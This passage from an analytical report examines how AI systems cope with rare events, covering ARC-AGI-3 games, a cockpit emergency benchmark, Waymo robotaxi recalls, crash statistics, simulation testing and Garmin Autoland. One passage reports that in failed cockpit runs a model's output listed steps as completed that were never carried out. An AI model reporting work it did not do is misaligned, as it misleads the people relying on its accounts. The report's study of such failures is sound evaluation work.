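A harness can also contain human solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University that was designed around three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. Perfect scores on the public games are weak evidence for the same reason. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho with a self-reported 100% on them, but a program that replays recorded human moves can also get 100%.

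### Turn-based games and falling aircraft

An ARC-AGI-3 game pauses until the player acts, but an aircraft without engines keeps descending. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.4 replies per run in AeroCopilotBench. If each reply took 20 seconds (an illustrative figure), an average run would last about four and a half minutes. At Flight 009's initial rate of descent, the aircraft would lose about 5,600 feet in that time.

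Exploration is also much safer in a game. A player can press a key to see what it does, and at worst loses some points or has to restart the level. A pilot who pulls a fire handle to see what happens may lose an engine for good. The foundation's measure gives higher scores to players who explore less, but a wasted move lowers the score by the same amount whether it was harmless or disastrous.

The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A player used to such games might reasonably have stopped trying to restart Flight 009's engines long before the aircraft reached clean air.

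Finally, the games have a solution, and the screen gives the player enough information to find it, but an emergency may offer neither. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that Astra's result does not prove it has human-level general intelligence.

Some of the methods may still transfer to emergencies. One agent on the community leaderboard, Retrodict, must show that a suspected rule explains the game's recorded history before it can take more actions. *Schema* (2026) likewise presents an agent that models an unknown environment by writing a program. An emergency system could test its explanations against recorded instrument readings without touching the controls.

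### Driving models that give reasons

Drivers also have to act while the situation changes, usually within seconds. Some driving models, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 from 2025, describe a scene and give a reason in words before they choose a path. This approach is attractive because an event can be rare in driving recordings but common in text. A driving model may never have been trained on recordings of a mattress falling from a lorry, but many people have written about loose loads, and a model also trained on text could connect the two.

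Putting the reason into words takes time, and at 30 metres a second, a car travels 15 metres during a half-second delay. The words may also have little to do with what the car does. In some of the failed cockpit runs, the model's output listed a step as completed when it had never been carried out. To test for this in a car, researchers could change the written reason, keep the images the same, and see whether the chosen path changes. If it doesn't, the written reason has no effect on the path.

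Tests of rare driving events also tend to use events that someone has recorded or thought to simulate, so they can show only whether reasoning in words helps in rare but known situations.

### Adaptive reasoning or recombination

Astra's performance on the semi-private games is the best evidence that these systems now reason adaptively. The controls and goals differ from game to game, so a model has to use what it has just seen and can't succeed by remembering which key to press. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who describes the result as a "meaningful step change" in the ability to solve novel environments.

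Astra also did this with fewer actions than most people. The foundation had expected humans to remain better than AI at exploring efficiently, but it now finds that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules.

The opposing view is that the models recombine what they have read or practised. *ARC-AGI-3*, published before Astra, argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if their training covers it well and they can check their answers exactly. Its main evidence comes from an earlier set of puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzle set's own numbering of colours, which nobody had given it, so it had probably seen many such puzzles in training.

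A developer can take this much further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. A new puzzle will then probably be close to one the model has practised. Developers could do the same with games, and a high score would then partly reflect practice. The early models' confusion of new games with Breakout and Tetris also looks like recombination, as does the habit of opening vents to clear smoke during a fire.

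The paper adds that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a field. This seems too strong. The Delft pilots did far better after varied practice, so people depend on relevant experience as well.

Recombination would sometimes be enough, since known facts about rock and combustors could have explained what happened to Flight 009. Adapting matters most when the instruments show that the familiar explanation is wrong, because a system that only recombines will keep to that explanation instead of giving it up. The electrical fire is an example of recombining and Astra's checking program is an example of adapting, but these were different models on different tasks. Yuan and colleagues did not test Astra, so we don't know whether it would have turned off the standby battery.

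### Tests that would separate the two

Researchers could start by rewiring the simulated Cessna so that the usual procedure leaves an unexpected circuit feeding the fire, and the instruments show which one. A model that relied on remembered procedures would do much worse than in the ordinary Cessna, while an adaptive one would do almost as well. Researchers could also make two instruments disagree without telling the model which was wrong. Human pilots should fly the same scenarios, because a large drop in the model's performance would be weaker evidence that it relied on memory if the pilots' performance dropped too.

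DiG-bench compares how models play a game when they are told its rules and when they are not. If a model fails only when it has to discover the rules, it is weak at diagnosis. If it also fails when it knows them, the problem is in planning or in carrying out the plan.

The most direct test of recombination would remove the relevant examples from the training data, as the cyclone experiment did. One could train a language model without any text that discusses volcanic ash and aircraft together, then describe the smell, the glow and the failing engines and ask for a diagnosis. A good answer would show that the model had worked out the connection from separate facts. But removing every relevant passage would be difficult, and retraining a large model is expensive. A smaller model trained only on texts from before June 1982 would be cheaper, but it could fail just because it was too small.

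Events that happened after a model's training data ends are easier to use as tests. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ends. But the game is a sequel, so the model could have read a lot about the original. For accidents, testers could give a model only the information the crew had, in the order they received it, and compare its advice with what investigators later found.

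Such a test would also need ordinary flights and common faults. If every case had an exotic cause, a model that always suspected one would score highly, as in the forecaster's dilemma.

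## Robotaxis and automatic landing in service

A system in public service has to deal with whatever happens around it, not just the events testers chose for a benchmark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, leads the American robotaxi business and has more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Its driving software combines learned networks with rules written by engineers. Outsiders usually can't tell which caused a failure, so Waymo's record is evidence about the whole service, including the remote staff and the managers who decide when to stop it.

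### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to an estimated 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Ismail, 2025, *Waymos Just Gave Up*). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars' rule for dark signals was to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car could also send its choice to a remote worker for confirmation, a precaution Waymo had introduced in its early days. So many cars did this at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in traffic for an answer.

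A queue of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get five. If a blackout raises the number to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After five minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes. Each waiting car may also block a lane, which can create more unusual situations where other cars need help.

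Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that normal service had resumed by Sunday evening. Waymo then began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so they would cross dark junctions more decisively.

The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the rule itself mostly worked, but they don't give a success rate, because Waymo's account omits the number of requests and of cars that got stuck. Asking for help was also a sensible fallback for a single confused car. It failed because Waymo had sized it for an ordinary day, when few cars need help at the same time.

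### How a fleet fails together

Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have a 1% chance of freezing at a dark junction, independently of one another. On average ten will freeze, and the chance that more than 25 do is less than 1 in 50,000. Now suppose 1,000 robotaxis run the same program, and a blackout has a 1% chance of triggering a fault that stops them all. The average is still ten, but one blackout in 100 leaves 1,000 cars stopped in the road. Engineers call this a correlated failure. The average per car or per mile is the same in both cases, although they are very different for a city trying to get ambulances through.

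Real fleets fall somewhere in between, because cars on different streets receive different inputs. Like Waymo, the Chinese technology company Baidu has had this problem. In April 2026 at least a hundred of its robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in one city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

Aircraft designers have long worried about this kind of failure. Airbus has used flight-control computers with different hardware and separately written software, so that one mistake is less likely to disable all of them. A robotaxi company could run two versions of its program, but it would have to test and maintain both. Two versions trained on the same data might also make the same errors, as the learned weather models tended to. A second support centre wouldn't have helped in San Francisco unless it had enough staff for peak demand.

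Sharing a program also has an advantage over relying on 1,000 human drivers, because once engineers have fixed a fault, they can send the repair to every car within days.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. The water swept it into Salado Creek, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported, but no one was hurt.

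Waymo recalled all 3,791 cars with the software. In its recall form, it wrote that a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water on a faster road. NHTSA (2026) put it more bluntly, writing that the software may let the car slow and then drive into standing water.

Slowing down helps in a puddle but much less in a flood, because a car floats at the same depth whatever its speed. A 2.2-tonne car that covers 9 square metres displaces its own weight when the water is about 25 cm above its underside, so it floats, at least until water leaks in. Even before it floats, its tyres press less firmly on the road, so a current can push it sideways.

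One plausible reason the software slowed the car instead of stopping it is that a car stopped on a fast road could be hit from behind. The form's entry for the cause of the defect is blank.

Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the accident, was to narrow its operational design domain, using weather-related limits and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. This reduced the number of floods the cars met but did not change how they responded to water. A month later in Atlanta, one Waymo stalled with water almost up to its headlights, and another drove a local journalist through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded. Waymo paused service in six cities.

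San Francisco had its wettest 18 November since 1918. Waymo had already reduced the number of its cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), but the mayor said at least five got stuck on flooded streets. A passenger in one of them waited half an hour before remote staff moved the car to the right-hand lane.

This time, part of the trouble was that cars stopped. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that halted in front of water spouting from the street and blocked one of the few lanes drivers could still use. Another passenger wrote that his car had pulled over at least ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling at once, which would be the same bottleneck as in the blackout.

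Driving into deep water is a missed event and blocking a street over shallow water is a false alarm, so making one error rarer tends to make the other more common. If driving into deep water is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the road, the car should stop whenever there is more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the water is too deep. In a storm, that could mean stopping on street after street. Better measurements of depth would reduce both errors. The stops in November might mean that Waymo had made its cars more likely to stop since April, or just that the streets were slower and the water shallower. People misjudge floods too. San Francisco firefighters rescued two people from their cars on the same morning.

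Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Parking the whole fleet is a reliable fallback when someone can forecast the danger, but no one had forecast the substation fire.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo's next recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company also filled in, lists 13 incidents. On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days, as one would expect if cars with the same fault kept arriving at the same roadworks.

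Waymo gave two possible causes, a failure to recognise the construction zone and too much priority on avoiding other hazards. The way many driving programs choose a path helps explain the second. They give each possible path a penalty, which is a weighted sum of its risks, and choose the path with the lowest. If a lorry is merging nearby, staying in the lane might have a penalty of 8 and crossing a line of cones a penalty of 5, so the program crosses the cones. The weight given to crossing cones could be right for a single stray cone but too low for a row that protects workers.

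A passenger said his car sped up among the signs and flashing lights, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The repair improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and changed their priorities. It also made them slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, which is useful even when the detection is uncertain. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

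The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymos entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, banned the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV noted that the new incidents had happened despite the corrections made after May.

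Waymo then recalled 4,488 cars because of incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) counts eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. As with the floods, the first remedy was to keep cars away from the problem.

### Police instructions

On 6 November a Waymo on another freeway met a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Officers were using the break to clear debris. The Waymo tried to get past, and officers had to block it with their vehicles, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. It then stayed behind them.

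In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, motoring journalist Hogan recalls meeting his first traffic break without knowing what it was. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police officer, reasoning that an officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want anyone to speed past. His general understanding of what police do was enough for him to choose a good action before he knew what was happening, though one driver's memory can't show how often people get this right.

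Waymo's other November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes based on the company's filing. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

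The car could choose correctly only if its memory of the order still affected its decision after the officer was out of sight, as Yamin and colleagues' result about memory implies. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Which ability failed

Some entries in this table are uncertain, because Waymo has published little about what its software computed in each case.

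| Event | Ability that failed | What people had foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout, December 2025 | Acting: cars recognised dark signals, but some waited for an answer | Dark signals, but apparently not so many requests at once |
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Acting, and perhaps diagnosing the depth | Flooded roads |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April | Noticing | The closures, which the authorities had planned |
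| Coned-off lanes near San Francisco, May | Noticing or acting | Roadworks |
| Hand-signal collision, May | Acting, once the officer was out of sight | Hand signals, but perhaps not a blocked view |
| Traffic break, 6 November | Probably diagnosing | An established police manoeuvre |
| San Francisco storm, 18 November | Acting: at least one car blocked a usable lane | The storm and the flooding |

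Drivers, police and road authorities already knew about all of these kinds of events, and Waymo's software had some response to most of them, so none was unanticipated in the way that the 1982 ash encounter was. The blackout comes closest, although the unexpected problem arose in the support centre rather than on the road. The record is therefore mainly evidence about rare but known situations. If a system handles those unreliably, there is little reason to expect it to do better with unknown ones.

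An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would not have prevented most of these failures. In San Antonio, for example, the car had already detected the water but lacked a good rule for what to do next.

### Crash statistics

Waymo's average safety record looks much better than these failures suggest. In 2025 Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo employees published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, had earlier compared insurance claims. Waymo also publishes running totals, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quotes one set from late 2025.

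| Comparison | Waymo's mileage | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million miles | Human drivers on ordinary streets in the same cities | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million miles | Insured cars with human drivers in the same areas | 92% fewer injury claims |
| Waymo's totals | 127 million miles | Human drivers in the same cities | 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 91% fewer with serious injuries |

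By September 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. Waymo took part in all of these comparisons, so fully independent ones would be valuable. Still, the differences are large, and companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, which makes it harder to leave any out. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year. The fleet there had grown, so the count alone would be misleading.

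A system can be much safer than people on average but much more dangerous in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 0.7 in ordinary traffic. Suppose also that ten miles in every million involve something very unusual, and that a robotaxi has a 1% chance of an injury crash on each of them. Those miles add only 0.1 crashes. The total of 0.8 is 80% below the human rate, even if the robotaxi is ten times as likely as a person to crash on the unusual miles. If engineers eliminated every crash on those miles, the reduction would grow only from 80% to 82.5%.

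The statistics also leave out much of the harm in the cases above, because an empty car in a creek injures no one and neither do most cars that block a junction. The first comparison in the table also excludes freeways, so it doesn't cover freeway construction zones. When Waymo parks its cars in a storm, its mileage excludes the storm but the human figures include it. This bias is probably small, because there are few such days.

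Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions. Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The figure comes from applying the rule of three to the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

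### Simulating events that cars have not met

Because rare events take a long time to appear on the road, developers create many of them in simulators. In the simplest method, engineers alter a recorded drive, making a pedestrian step out earlier or a lorry brake harder, and run the driving program again to see what it does. The other drivers in the recording will not react if the program takes a different path, so better simulators model how people respond.

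Developers can also reconstruct events from police files. In 2021 Waymo researchers published simulations based on 72 fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. When they replaced the driver who had started the crash with Waymo's program, it avoided every crash. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because many of those drivers had been speeding or had run a red light, which the program would not normally do.

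A simulator can show rare events far more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. With n simulated trips, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × the sum over failed trips of (real probability of the scene / simulated probability of the scene)

Suppose one freeway trip in 10,000 passes a closed lane where the wind has knocked over most of the cones, and the simulator includes this scene in half of its trips. The scene is then 5,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, so each simulated failure there counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If the program fails there 100 times in 10,000 simulated trips, the estimate is 0.02 failures per 10,000 real trips, or two per million. At that rate, the company would need about 50 million real trips to record 100 such failures.

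The calculation requires the real probability of the scene, which no one knows for an event nobody has imagined. The simulated cones also have to look enough like real cones to the car's sensors.

Kochenderfer and colleagues first developed adaptive stress testing for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. In this method, a search program chooses the disturbances. It might vary a pedestrian's speed and the sensor errors, and it scores higher for combinations that cause a crash without being very improbable. The search can find failures that no engineer had thought of, but engineers choose what it can vary. If they leave out water depth, it won't find failures caused by flooding.

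Newer simulators generate scenes with learned world models. In February 2026 Waymo announced one based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which produces both camera images and matching readings from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Its examples included a tornado and an elephant. Engineers could use such a tool to check whether a car recognises a flooded road. It may be less reliable for predicting whether the car would float, because video models have been unreliable on physics. Someone also has to think of a situation before requesting it, so the simulator tests rare situations that are already known.

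### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

On the same day as the San Francisco blackout, a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Its Garmin Autoland system switched itself on, flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely. Garmin said it was the first use of Autoland from activation to landing in an actual emergency.

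Autoland is largely conventional software whose steps engineers have written out. It compares airports by distance, runway length, weather and other conditions, then uses satellite navigation to fly to the one it selects. Meanwhile, a synthetic voice tells air traffic controllers what is happening. After landing, the system brakes and shuts down the engines.

The voice on the radio reported that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said neither pilot was incapacitated. Both had put on oxygen masks, and they chose to leave the system on because they were in icy cloud over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure.

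Autoland detected the loss of pressure and took a good action, although it announced a wrong diagnosis. Its designers had made it act as if low cabin pressure meant that nobody could fly, because people can pass out within minutes without enough oxygen. If the pilots can still fly, this does little harm, since controllers clear a runway for an aircraft the crew could have landed and the pilots can still take over. Everyone on board could die if Autoland failed to act when the pilots had passed out.

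Autoland had an easier task than a robotaxi in some respects, although an aircraft can't pull over. Controllers kept other aircraft out of its way, the runway was in its database, and it did not have to wait for anyone's permission. Its designers had also prepared for loss of pressure. The system is designed for an aircraft that still flies more or less normally, so it would have been little use to the crews of Flight 009 or United 232.

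One success is weak evidence that Autoland is reliable, so most of the evidence has to come from tests and analysis done before certification. These are easier to do for a narrow task with written rules.

### Gaps in the service record

Near misses often go unnoticed, unlike crashes and blocked streets. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA. Robotaxis record far more detail than any pilot could remember, so their makers could in principle count every near miss, but they keep most of those recordings to themselves.

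The public's knowledge of these incidents therefore depends partly on who happened to be watching. People in another vehicle filmed the Waymo at the traffic break. Researchers also need to know how often cars met the same situation and handled it well. Waymo published that number for dark signals but left out the number of failures. It reported the failures at closed lanes, but researchers can't calculate a failure rate without the number of closures its cars passed correctly.

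Frequent repairs make the record even harder to use. After each repair, the earlier miles were driven by a version of the program that is no longer in use. If an event doesn't happen again, the repair may have worked, or the cars may not have met the situation since. Narrowing the operational design domain can also keep an event from reappearing in the record, because cars that stay off freeways can't enter closed freeway lanes.

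Repairs can be hard to confirm even for common situations. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least five more violations after the update, according to BGR. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, and The Straits Times reported that most of the violations had happened after the company said the remedy was in place. School bus drivers and cameras could check this repair almost every school day, but a repair for a rare flood may go untested for years.
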